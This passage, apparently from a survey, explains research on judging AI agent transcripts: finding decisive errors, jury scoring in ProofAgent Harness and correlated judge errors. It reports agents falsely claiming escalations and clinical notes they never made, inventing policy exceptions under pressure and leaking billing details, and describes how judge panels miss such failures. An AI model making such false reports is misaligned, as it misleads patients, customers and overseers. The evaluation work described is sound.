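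Predicting failure partway through a run is difficult. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried statistical detectors on 660 runs of *τ-bench*, using features such as run length and how the steps depend on one another. They measured the chance that a detector gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is guessing. No detector reached 0.70, whether it saw a quarter of the run or all of it. Detectors did better on coding runs, but largely because failed runs there were shorter. Nobody can tell when a run is a quarter done until it has ended, so even the quarter-run results don't show that a detector could warn of failure during a live run.

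### The decisive error

When a trajectory has ended in failure, a developer usually wants to find the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. For a failed trajectory of n steps, it is

t* = min { i : correcting step i and letting the agent continue leads to success }.

Taken literally, this definition requires someone to correct the step and run the agent again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that failures blamed on an agent's history require this test. The corrected reruns also have to succeed more often than uncorrected ones, as Li and colleagues' edited replays did. Most benchmarks use labels that take less work to produce. Either people read the trajectory and decide which correction would have made the run succeed, or researchers plant a mistake in a run and label that step.

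An error is decisive only for a particular failure. In the shop conversation, the exception invented in turn 2 is probably the decisive error behind the false report in turn 4, but it is unrelated to the disclosure in turn 3.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) largely started research on locating decisive errors and introduced the Who&When benchmark. Its 184 failed traces come from 127 *multi-agent systems*, in which several language-model agents work on a task together. Automatically generated systems produced 126 of the traces, averaging 9 steps, and hand-built systems produced the other 58, averaging 29. The paper tested three ways of using a judge. The judge can read the whole trace and name a step, read one step at a time until it finds the error, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining trace contains the error.

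Judges have improved a lot since then but are still unreliable. In a 2026 comparison, GPT-4o, reading everything at once, found the labelled step in about 15% of the short traces and 7% of the long ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives results for newer models with plain prompting.

| Judge | Exact step, short traces | Exact step, long traces |
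|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

The percentages for long traces are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the sample was 28 traces and that Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by only one. Zhao and colleagues reached a similar result on all 126 short traces. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45.2% of them, and repeated runs with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 gave 45% to 50%. Random guessing scored 11.9%. Current judges find the exact step in about half of short traces and roughly a third of long ones.

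Judges find it easier to identify the agent responsible than the turn. Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of the long traces. This helps a developer with a team of agents, but it is no use in a conversation with a single agent.

Who&When is small. Its successor, Who&When Pro (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), has 12,326 traces, but its size may make results look more precise than they are. If researchers plant ten different errors in one run, the ten results are not independent, and the documentation for Who&When Pro doesn't identify which traces came from the same original run. Zhao and colleagues left the dataset out of CatchBench partly for this reason.

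### Why judges choose a later step

A mistake is often less noticeable than its consequences. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this *downstream contamination*. In one Who&When trace, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spends the next steps trying to recover. The failed recoveries look worse than the click, so a judge that rates each step separately is likely to choose one of them as the mistake.

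Their method, SOAP, passes some of the blame backwards. It first uses the internal activations of a small open model to give each step an error score, S(i). It then estimates how much each later step draws on step i, using the model's *attention*, the weights it gives to earlier text. The final score is

S′(i) = S(i) + γ × B(i),

where B(i) is the average error score of the later steps, weighted by their dependence on step i, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much blame to pass back. With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the exact step in 48% of short Who&When traces and 34% of long ones. The same model scored 17% and 11% when it simply read the trace and named a step. This puts a small model close to the best commercial models in Zheng and colleagues' table, although the test samples differ. SOAP needs no labelled steps to build its scores, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues did use some labelled traces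 to choose its settings.

Small models' activations may also contain more information about the error than their answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to pick out the decisive step. With Qwen 7B, the probe was right on 48% of the short traces, compared with 14% for the best prompt. But they trained the probe on labelled traces from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned patterns specific to that benchmark, such as how early the errors tend to come.

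A different approach is to ask the judge narrower questions. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, which first turns the trace into a graph of reasoning and action steps. It then checks separately for each of ten kinds of failure, such as an action that doesn't match the purpose stated just before it. Finally, it chooses the failure that best explains the bad outcome.

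AgentErrata is the researchers' own set of 303 traces with planted faults. On it, a GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 judge that read the whole trace at once found the exact step of the fault in only 2% to 4% of cases, while AgentScope found it in 28% to 31%. When answers within three steps counted as correct, AgentScope's best result was 54%.

Part of the gap comes from the dataset, because Bi and colleagues planted the same ten kinds of failure that AgentScope checks for. This overlap can't explain all of it, since a plain judge given the same list did no better than 4%. But on Who&When, where the mistakes arose naturally, AgentScope loses much of its advantage. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope and a plain judge reading one step at a time each found 25% of the errors in short traces, while in long traces the judge found 24% and AgentScope 22%. The 2% to 4% figure also depends on the model and the prompt. On AgentErrata,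 DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 18% by reading one step at a time. AgentScope also needs many model calls, with 242 for a 120-step trace.

Bi and colleagues attribute some of the difference to how each method defines the error to find. Who&When generally labels the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the most consequential one. A capable agent may fix its first mistake, and blaming that mistake for the failure would then be wrong. When GPT-5.1 disagreed with the Who&When label, it often chose a later step in the same chain of errors, such as the point where the agent submitted a wrong answer without checking it. Exact-step scoring gives that choice no more credit than a random guess, although a developer might find it as useful as the labeled step.

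When Bi and colleagues gave judges the correct solution to the task, the results changed little and sometimes got worse.

### A range of steps with a stated chance of being right

Since judges so often miss the exact step, it may be more useful for them to narrow the search. The method of Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, returns a run of consecutive steps with a chosen probability, such as 80%, of containing the decisive error. It relies on *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off using cases with known answers. The version for errors that tend to come early works like this:

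1. A judge scores every step for how likely it is to be the decisive error.
2. For each of n failed trajectories with a known decisive error, the method adds up the scores from the first step to the error and divides by the length of the trajectory. Call the result S.
3. It sorts the n values of S from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off q.
4. In a new failed trajectory, it keeps steps from the start for as long as the running total, divided by the length, is no more than q.

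Suppose there are nine known trajectories, so q is the eighth smallest value. If the new trajectory comes from the same source, its own S is equally likely to take any of the ten possible ranks. It has an 80% chance of being no larger than q, and whenever that happens, the steps kept will include the error. In general, for a permitted error rate α,

P(decisive error is among the steps kept) ≥ 1 − α.

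The argument holds even if the judge is bad, though a bad judge leaves more steps to search. On Who&When, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a target of 80%, the best version removed 31% of the trace on average, which would leave about 20 steps to read in a 29-step trace.

A better judge doesn't necessarily help much. On mathematical tasks, Feng and colleagues trained a small model that found the exact step 73% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-4o mini. In one dataset where the errors came early, the method removed 65% of the trace with the trained judge and 64% with GPT-4o mini, so nearly all the benefit came from knowing where errors tend to fall. When the method could keep scattered steps instead of only consecutive ones, it removed 78% with the trained judge and 21% with GPT-4o mini. Consecutive steps are easier for a person to read and let a developer restart the agent just before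 them, but requiring them can discard most of the information a good judge provides.

The 80% guarantee applies on average across trajectories, so it may not hold for a particular one. It also requires the known trajectories to resemble the new ones, so a developer who changes the agent or the tester may need to label a fresh set. Like Who&When, the method assumes a single decisive error, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that small errors can accumulate into a large one, as with the shop's five credits.

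### Right verdict, right turn, right kind of failure

A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, test for this with pairs of conversations about the same document. One conversation in each pair has a single planted flaw in one turn, and the judge must name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of failure. With y for the verdict, r for the turn and t for the type, a hat for the judge's answer and a star for the correct one, the score is

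c = 1 if ŷ = y*, r̂ = r* and t̂ = t*; otherwise c = 0.

A judge that guesses at random picks the better conversation half the time. The *joint criterion* also requires it to identify the right turn and the right failure type. With five turns and seven failure types, a guessing judge would meet that criterion only once in 70 attempts on average.

Several of the types of flaw suit multi-turn tests because the judge can only see them by comparing turns. Examples are self-contradiction, where the agent reverses an earlier correct claim, and forgetting an instruction that the user gave at the start. In both conversations of a pair, the agent could commit the flaw, but it does so in only one, so a judge can't find the worse conversation just by looking for difficult questions.

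The researchers tested 21 judges, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first. The weaker judges tended to label everything as evasion, one of the seven failure types, and the weakest chose it 42 percentage points more often than it occurred. An audit by such a judge could convince a developer that the agent is evasive when its fault is something else, such as refusing questions it could have answered. Scoring the judges without considering the failure type hardly changed their ranking, so this simpler test may be enough to choose a judge, but it doesn't show whether the judge's diagnoses are right.

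Planted flaws give the benchmark a clear but imperfect answer key. Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand and found that 17 were mislabelled or ambiguous. These were concentrated among the pairs that judges found hardest, so the published benchmark leaves out the hardest 5%. The judges' rankings also depend on which model writes the conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the original pairs and ranked second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third.

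### Is there always one right turn?

All of these benchmarks assume that each failure has one correct location. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested this assumption by having three experts independently label every step of 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert considered a cause of the failure, all three experts marked only 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

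Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what the agents should have done. In one example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts their decision to start by writing code. The two analysts place the first mistake at different steps, and no one can tell from the trace which of them is right.

However, the figures probably overstate disagreement about the decisive error. The experts could mark any number of steps, and nobody asked them to choose the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. A step that only one expert marked might reflect a difference in perspective, a real error that the other two missed, or a minor fault that one expert took too seriously.

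In and colleagues replace the single right answer with a ranking that puts the steps marked by the most experts first. They ran each judge three times, ranked its answers in the same way and measured how well the two rankings matched, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made judges look worse than they are. The ranking is fairer when several answers are reasonable, but it is also more forgiving, and 0.44 on long runs is still far from a perfect match.

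People agree more when they have a specific claim to check. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators decided whether a judge's flag was right, which is easier than searching a whole trace for the cause. On the 15 trajectories that all three annotators reviewed, their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.78. For a test like the shop's, this is a reason to ask about each rule at each turn rather than ask where the conversation went wrong.

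### What a quoted passage proves

A program can confirm that the judge's quotation is in the transcript, as in Quan and colleagues' method, but this doesn't show that the label is correct. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators considered 844 flags correctly placed, but 289 of these, about a third, came with a poor explanation. All 289 could have included a quotation from the right step and so passed the check.

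A quotation is good evidence of what the agent said but weaker evidence of what it did, as the false report in turn 4 shows. A single passage also can't prove that something is missing. To support the verdict on turn 3, the judge can quote the order lookup, but a person or program must search everything before it to confirm that the agent didn't check identity. Every passing verdict has the same problem, because one good sentence doesn't rule out a bad one elsewhere in the turn.

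A quotation also can't show that the quoted turn caused the failure. Showing that requires a rerun with the turn corrected. The quotation is mainly useful because it lets a person quickly compare the passage with the rule it is supposed to break. To find what the judge overlooked, the person still has to read the rest of the transcript.

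## How does a jury of models score a finished conversation?

Each audit so far comes from one judge, so the verdict on the shop's agent depends on a single model's tendencies. A *jury* is several judges that score the same transcript, plus a rule for combining their scores.

Later work on juries usually starts from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). At the time, most evaluators who used a model as a judge used GPT-4 alone. Verga and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each juror scored the answers separately. The researchers took the majority vote on right-or-wrong questions and the average on 1-to-5 scales, where three jurors often produced no majority. The jury cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4.

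In the main test, judges decided whether a model's reply to a factual question contained the correct answer. The jury agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on all three sets of questions. The gap was largest on Natural Questions, where the jury's kappa was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627. But most of that gap came from the choice of jurors. Each of the small models on the jury beat GPT-4 alone, and the jury's kappa was only 0.014 higher than its best member's. GPT-4's kappa also rose to 0.725 when the researchers told it not to overthink.

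Pooling had two clearer benefits. The researchers didn't have to guess which juror to trust, since the best one changed from one set of questions to another. Pooling also reduced the effect of models favouring themselves. On one set of harder questions, models tended to get their most inflated scores when they judged themselves.

### How ProofAgent Harness runs a test

Judging a 25-turn conversation is much harder than matching a short answer to a reference. Bousetouane designed ProofAgent Harness, released in May 2026, to judge such conversations. A test of the shop's agent would run like this.

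1. A *planner* reads a description of the agent's job and picks *traps* from a library. A trap is a text file that describes one way to provoke a failure, with sample messages and criteria for passing and failing. The library has 183 of them in 11 families, such as social engineering, invented facts and misuse of tools. The planner also arranges for later turns to exploit earlier concessions, as the shop's customer did in turn 4.
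2. The tester turns each planned trap into a message that fits the conversation so far. It gives no scores. The software does record warning signs, such as an action the agent claims to have taken without a matching tool call, and shows them to the jurors.
3. After the last turn, three jurors read the whole transcript. Each gives a score from 0 to 10 on five metrics: task success, hallucination resistance (not inventing facts, policies or tool results), safety, instruction following and manipulation resistance.
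4. A consensus step compares the jurors' scores, sends disputed metrics back to them if the user has chosen this, and combines the results.
5. A reporter model writes up the scores with the turns and quotations that support them.

The jurors have different instructions, or *personas*. The rigorous juror applies strict standards of evidence and policy, the lenient juror gives credit for partial progress and reasonable intentions, and the contrarian juror looks for hidden failures. All three normally run on the same model. Bousetouane explains in the software's documentation that one setting determines the model for the planner, tester, jurors and reporter. A model that doesn't treat an invented exception as serious could therefore fail to test for it and also miss it when judging the conversation.

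The jurors' evidence depends on what the developer supplies. If the developer leaves out the agent's instructions and documents, the software caps the score for instruction following at 5 and the score for hallucination resistance at 8.

### From three scores to one

Let s_j be juror j's score on one metric. The *spread* is the gap between the highest and lowest scores:

Δ = max(s_j) − min(s_j).

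If Δ exceeds a threshold θ, which the documentation sets at 2 points, the metric counts as contested. What happens next depends on the mode:

- **Independent.** The first scores stand, whatever the spread.
- **Delphi.** Each juror reads the others' reasons and scores the contested metric again. This is the default and costs about half as much again as independent scoring.
- **Debate.** A contested metric can go through several rounds of discussion and rescoring, at three to five times the cost of independent scoring.

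The score for the metric is the median of the latest scores, and its *confidence* is

C = 1 − Δ / 10,

where Δ is now the spread of those latest scores. The overall score is the plain average of the five medians, unless the user sets weights.

The software also looks for two suspicious patterns. A *plateau warning* appears when the five medians have a high average μ and a small standard deviation σ:

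σ < ε and μ > τ,

where ε and τ are thresholds. Uniformly high scores may mean that the traps were too easy or that the jurors weren't distinguishing the metrics, although an agent that really is good at everything would trigger the same warning. The software records *dissent* when at least one juror's score is below the median by more than a set margin δ:

median − s_j > δ.

Suppose the jury is scoring the shop's agent on manipulation resistance. The lenient juror gives 8 because the agent refused the refund to the end. The rigorous juror gives 4 because the agent invented an exception under pressure. The contrarian gives 3 because the agent then also claimed to have escalated the request. The spread is 5, the median is 4 and the confidence is 0.5.

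In Delphi mode, a spread of 5 triggers a second round. The jurors read one another's reasons and then give 5, 4 and 4. The median is still 4, but confidence rises to 0.9.

### What the confidence figure measures

The jurors had no new evidence in the second round, only the same transcript, and nobody checked the policy or the tool log again. The formula gives 0.9 whether the lenient juror noticed the invented exception it had missed, which would be a real improvement, or just adopted the other two jurors' view.

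The formula measures how much the jurors agree, which is useful but isn't the chance that the score is right. Three jurors that all accept the agent's false report of an escalation can have a confidence of 1. The scale is also awkward, because three jurors choosing numbers between 0 and 10 at random would have an average spread of 5, and so an average confidence of 0.5, the same as in the first round.

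Final confidence also tends to be high because, with a threshold of 2, any metric whose confidence starts below 0.8 goes back to the jurors. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the jurors agreed from the start or converged after reading each other's assessments. Publishing the first-round scores beside the final ones would show this and require no extra scoring.

The dissent record has a similar gap because it ignores unusually high scores. The lenient juror's 8 would never count as dissent, although it was 4 points above the median. Low scores do matter more, since a low score may come from the only juror that detected a serious failure. If the jurors give 9, 8 and 2, the 2 may reflect a missing identity check that the others overlooked, yet the median would still be 8. But the software checks for dissent only after any second round, so if that juror moves from 2 to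 7, the low score is lost and no dissent is recorded.

### A small model against a large one

Bousetouane tested agents for medical triage, privacy and security, code generation and customer support. Each agent ran on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 and faced 25 turns of pressure, with the jury in debate mode. The experiment compared a large and a small version of the harness. In the large version, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each tested and judged the agents running on the other model, and GPT-4.1 filled in when a provider's safety filter blocked a scoring request. The small version used a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model running on a local computer. The table gives the median overall scores.

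| Domain | GPT-5.5 agent, large harness | GPT-5.5 agent, small harness | Opus 4.7 agent, large harness | Opus 4.7 agent, small harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | 7.8 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Privacy and security | 8.4 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Code generation | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Customer support | 6.6 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

Seven of the eight pairs differ by 0.4 or less. According to the documentation, users should expect scores to vary by about 0.5 when Anthropic models run the harness, so the small version's scores in those seven pairs are about as close as that variation allows.

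This test is less demanding than it looks, because the large harness's scores all lie between 6.6 and 9.0. A program that gave every agent 8.2 would have come within 0.4 of the large harness's score in four of the eight cases. The exception, the GPT-5.5 customer-support agent, is also the case where a warning would have been most useful. It had the lowest score from the large harness but tied for the highest from the small one.

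Two harnesses can produce similar totals but different scores on individual metrics. On the Opus agents, the small harness scored task success one point higher than the large one did, but it scored three other metrics half a point lower. On the GPT-5.5 agents, it scored instruction following 1.5 points higher. These differences would lead a developer to different repairs depending on which harness they used.

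Bousetouane concludes that a harness's ability comes from the whole process of traps, planning, pressure and jury scoring, not just from the model's size. That may be true, but the experiment can't show it, because the small model never scored a conversation without the rest of the process. Also, in the four conversations the paper describes in detail, the large model only rescored transcripts that the small one had produced. Their agreement there is about scoring, and doesn't show whether a larger model would have found more failures as the tester.

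Scores from the large harness are also a poor guide to which agent is better, because a different model judged each group. The median score across the four domains is 8.7 for the Opus agents and 7.5 for the GPT-5.5 agents, a gap of 1.2 points. Under the small harness, where Gemma judged both groups, the gap is 0.6.

### Two conversations from the experiment

One of the four detailed conversations contains the same failure as turn 4 in the shop. The tester reminded the medical triage agent that it had promised to escalate a case and add a clinical note, and asked for the case number and the time of the note. The agent replied that it had escalated the case and added the note, but the tool log contained neither call.

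The small harness detected this and lowered the agent's scores for safety and manipulation resistance. That is a success for a 4-billion-parameter model, but the jurors probably weren't solely responsible. The planner had chosen a trap for this failure, and before any juror reads the transcript, the software can flag an action the agent claimed to take without making a tool call.

The false report was rated only a soft failure, and the agent still scored 7.4 overall in the harness and 7.8 in the large harness. That severity rating is harder to accept, because a patient in that position might wait for help that nobody has requested. Averaging across metrics hides a dangerous act just as averaging across turns does, so a clinic would need a separate rule that fails any agent that reports an escalation it didn't make.

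The conversation that received the 9.0 and the 6.6 is more ambiguous. The tester asked the customer-support agent to write a short scene in which a representative gives in to pressure and confirms a customer's card details. In the agent's scene, the representative confirms that the renewal will be charged to the Amex card on file. The small jury treated this as a harmless training example and recorded no failures. The large jury recorded four soft failures, on the grounds that a story can still disclose protected billing information.

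The paper treats the large jury as correct, but no person labelled the conversation. Whether that jury was correct should depend on whether the details in the scene matched the customer's real account. The small jury recorded no failures, so disagreement among its three personas is unlikely to have revealed the problem. It was found because a different model read the transcript.

Because the experiment has no human labels, it shows how closely a small model's scores match a large model's, but not how often either is right. An independent comparison with human reviewers would be especially valuable because Bousetouane based his conclusions on software that his own company maintains. It would also be fairly easy, since the harness keeps each transcript and its scores.

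### When one judge fails badly

Using the median protects the jury's result from a single extreme score. The table compares the median with the mean and with a majority vote in which each juror passes the agent if they score it 6 or above.

| Situation | Scores | Mean | Median | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disagreement | 8, 4, 3 | 5.0 | 4 | Fail |
| One unreadable reply recorded as 0 | 8, 7, 0 | 5.0 | 7 | Pass |
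| Two unreadable replies recorded as 0 | 8, 0, 0 | 2.7 | 0 | Fail |
| One juror alone notices a serious failure | 9, 8, 2 | 6.3 | 8 | Pass |

With three jurors, the median and the majority vote can each tolerate one faulty juror but not two. When an odd number of jurors give pass-or-fail verdicts, the two methods give the same result. When jurors give numeric scores, the majority vote discards more information than the median because a 6 and a 10 both count as a pass.

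*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a paper from Amazon Web Services at a workshop of the ICML conference, studies the problem mathematically. Suppose N jurors score an answer whose true score is y, and juror i fails with probability α_i. When it fails, its average score is μ_i instead of y. The jury's mean is then wrong by an average of

(1/N) × [α₁(μ₁ − y) + … + α_N(μ_N − y)].

If nothing limits μ_i, one juror can pull the mean as far as it likes, and adding jurors does not guarantee protection. Acharya and colleagues therefore recommend the *geometric median*. If each juror's scores on all the metrics form a point in space, the geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to the jurors' points:

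z = argmin Σ ‖z − s_j‖.

ProofAgent Harness takes the median of each metric separately, which can miss a juror whose scores look reasonable one at a time but odd together. For example, a juror might give 0 on one metric and 5 on another when the true score on both is 2.5.

Acharya and colleagues tested the idea with 13 open models on three existing sets of rated answers. They formed juries of three and replaced between 0% and 50% of the scores with bad ones. The effect was most dramatic when the replacements were extreme numbers. On answers that people had rated from 0 to 4, the typical error of one jury's mean reached about 4,951, compared with 9.2 for the geometric median. Errors that large make both results useless, but rejecting any score above 4 would have prevented most of the damage. When scores must stay between 0 and 10, a single juror can move the mean of three by at most 3.3 points.

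Bad scores that stay within the scale give a fairer comparison. When the researchers set 30% of the scores to random combinations of the lowest and highest values, the typical error for a jury of small models was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. Separate medians did worse than the geometric median here but matched it on the other kinds of bad scores. When the bad scores were all zeros, the mean and the geometric median performed about the same.

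The failure that the paper documents in practice is a false zero, which its software records whenever it can't read a juror's reply. This happened in 0.6% of cases on one dataset and 3.4% on another, although the smallest model's rate on the second was 33%. On average, these natural failure rates are far below the 30% in the headline comparison. With no planted errors, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. That is a small increase in exchange for protection against bad scores, but the experiments don't show that the protection outweighs it at ordinary failure rates.

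Leaving an unreadable reply out of the scores is simpler than using robust averaging to limit its effect. ProofAgent Harness can send the request to a backup model, and it stops with an error if the user hasn't chosen one. Robust averaging is more useful for failures that a program can't recognise, such as a juror that gives everything 10.

It has a drawback in safety testing, however, because it treats a score that differs from the others as wrong. In the last row of the table, that score is the most important. A pass-or-fail jury can use a different rule for such cases. For example, a jury could have three judges that make their errors independently, each catching 70% of failures and clearing 90% of sound conversations, like the judge in the first section.

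| Rule for failing a conversation | Failures caught | Sound conversations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 70% | 90% |
| At least two of three judges | 78% | 97% |
| Any one of three judges | 97% | 73% |
| All three judges | 34% | 99.9% |

A two-of-three rule, which ADVERSA also used, improves both rates. A team that cares most about sensitivity might still prefer to fail a conversation whenever any judge objects, and have people review the extra false alarms. In practice, judge models share many of their errors, so the differences between these rules will be smaller than if their errors were independent.

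### Three prompts or three models?

A jury can use different models, as Verga and colleagues did, or different prompts, as ProofAgent Harness does. Prompted personas are easier to set up than multiple models, but they can fail to add independent opinions in two ways.

Giving a judge different personas may hardly change its verdict. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave small models six personas, including a strict and a lenient one, and asked them to mark answers as correct or incorrect. For the best judges, accuracy varied by no more than 0.55% across personas. Three personas of such a model are therefore close to one judge voting three times. However, most of the questions had a definite answer, and a persona has more room to influence a score out of 10 for something like manipulation resistance.

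A persona can also change how strict a juror is without helping it detect anything new. If the lenient juror always scores highest and the contrarian always lowest, the median is the rigorous juror's score, as is the median of 4 in the shop example. The other two jurors then affect only the confidence, which would largely measure how much the persona prompts differ.

Different models make somewhat more varied mistakes than one model answering repeatedly. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured this on reasoning problems, where a correlation of 1 means that errors always coincide. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Different models' mistakes still overlap a good deal, and in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine leading models carried about as much information as two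 independent ones.

The gain in accuracy or consistency from using a jury can be small. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of three strong models added only 0.06% to accuracy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often judges gave inconsistent verdicts when comparing pairs of answers. On hard pairs, the rate was 25.0% for the best model in a strong panel and 24.5% for the panel as a whole.

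Some evidence also supports varying the prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that combining one model's verdicts on five paraphrases of a prompt was more reliable than combining different models' verdicts on a single prompt. But its method treats the five verdicts as independent, which the paper acknowledges may be wrong because they come from the same model.

Combining scores from paraphrases of the same question can cancel a model's sensitivity to wording. Jurors given different personas are told to apply different standards, so combining their scores mixes those standards. Varying the instructions also doesn't reliably vary the errors. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which tested models on competition mathematics, giving one model several problem-solving strategies did not improve its majority vote. Changes to prompts moved the score by about 2 points, while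 the gap between a larger and a smaller model was 8 points.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model caused more disagreement between judges than any other part of the design. It also tested every possible group of three judges, and found that groups of different models had less bias when their prompts and rating scales could also differ than when these stayed the same.

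The simplest improvement for a developer using ProofAgent Harness would be to have a second model score the saved transcript before relying on a high confidence figure. This costs much less than repeating the conversation, and it is how Bousetouane found the 2.4-point disagreement over the customer-support agent.

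## How much does each extra judge add?

The usual argument for larger juries rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each of k judges, with k odd, is right with probability p, and the judges make their errors independently. A majority vote is then right with probability

P = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(k − i), summed over every i greater than k/2,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to pick i judges out of k. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as judges join. With p at 70%, three judges reach 78% and nine reach 90%. If p is below one half, P falls towards 0.

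Adding judges and taking a majority vote makes verdicts worse on any kind of transcript that each judge usually gets wrong, even if the judges are right about most transcripts overall. In Im's study, GPT-4.1 mini caught 1 of the 11 forbidden writes, or 9%. A majority vote of three independent judges with that catch rate would catch about 2%.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. If every judge reading the shop conversation tends to accept "I've escalated your case" as true, adding a third judge won't correct the error in turn 4.

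### From correlation to a number of votes

Give each judge a list with a 1 for every transcript it gets wrong and a 0 for every transcript it gets right. The correlation between two judges' lists, φ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If each list has variance σ² and the average correlation between pairs is φ, the share of judges that are wrong about a transcript has variance

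(σ² / k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ].

For n independent judges the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of votes*:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli takes this formula from survey statistics, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers and so count as fewer independent respondents. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ but never passes it. The table uses φ = 0.391, the average in Kohli's main experiment.

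| Judges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The second judge adds 0.44 of an independent vote, and the ninth adds 0.04. If each judge catches 70% of failures, as in earlier sections, a majority of three independent judges catches 78%. With a correlation of φ = 0.391, that falls to about 72% under the beta-binomial, a common model of correlated votes. In the same model, adding more judges with that correlation never raises the rate above about 75%.

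### Nine judges and 3,000 short questions

Kohli's study, from May 2026, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

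To find out what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli simulated them:

1. Sort the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them.
2. For each judge and each group, count how often the judge gives each label when a particular label is correct.
3. For every item, draw nine votes at random from these frequencies, each without regard to the others, and take the majority. Repeat this 10,000 times.

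The simulated judges are exactly as accurate as the real ones and find the same groups of items hard, but they share no other errors.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the jury | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of the simulated jury | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

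The real jury fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated one. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 90.9% of those answers were right, so about one in eleven was wrong. If nine judges of this quality were independent, only about one in 5,000 of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong. A developer who skips human review whenever the judges all agree is therefore taking a much larger risk than they would with independent judges.

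Some of the judges' shared errors may come from ambiguous items. All nine judges missed the "correct" label on 51 MNLI items, but on 22 of these, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen that label. Ambiguity can't explain all of the overlap, though, because the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

Changing the prompt's wording, the label order or the output's randomness hardly affected the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective votes to 1.94. Using different companies' models didn't help much either, because errors correlated at about 0.44 between models of the same family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.60.

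Kohli estimates that people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same items, based on drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100. This method treats the annotators as interchangeable. The estimate describes strangers picked from a crowd, and reviewers who trained together on one company's policy might share more of their mistakes. The comparison also favours people because their most common answer counts as correct, even if nearly everyone made the same mistake.

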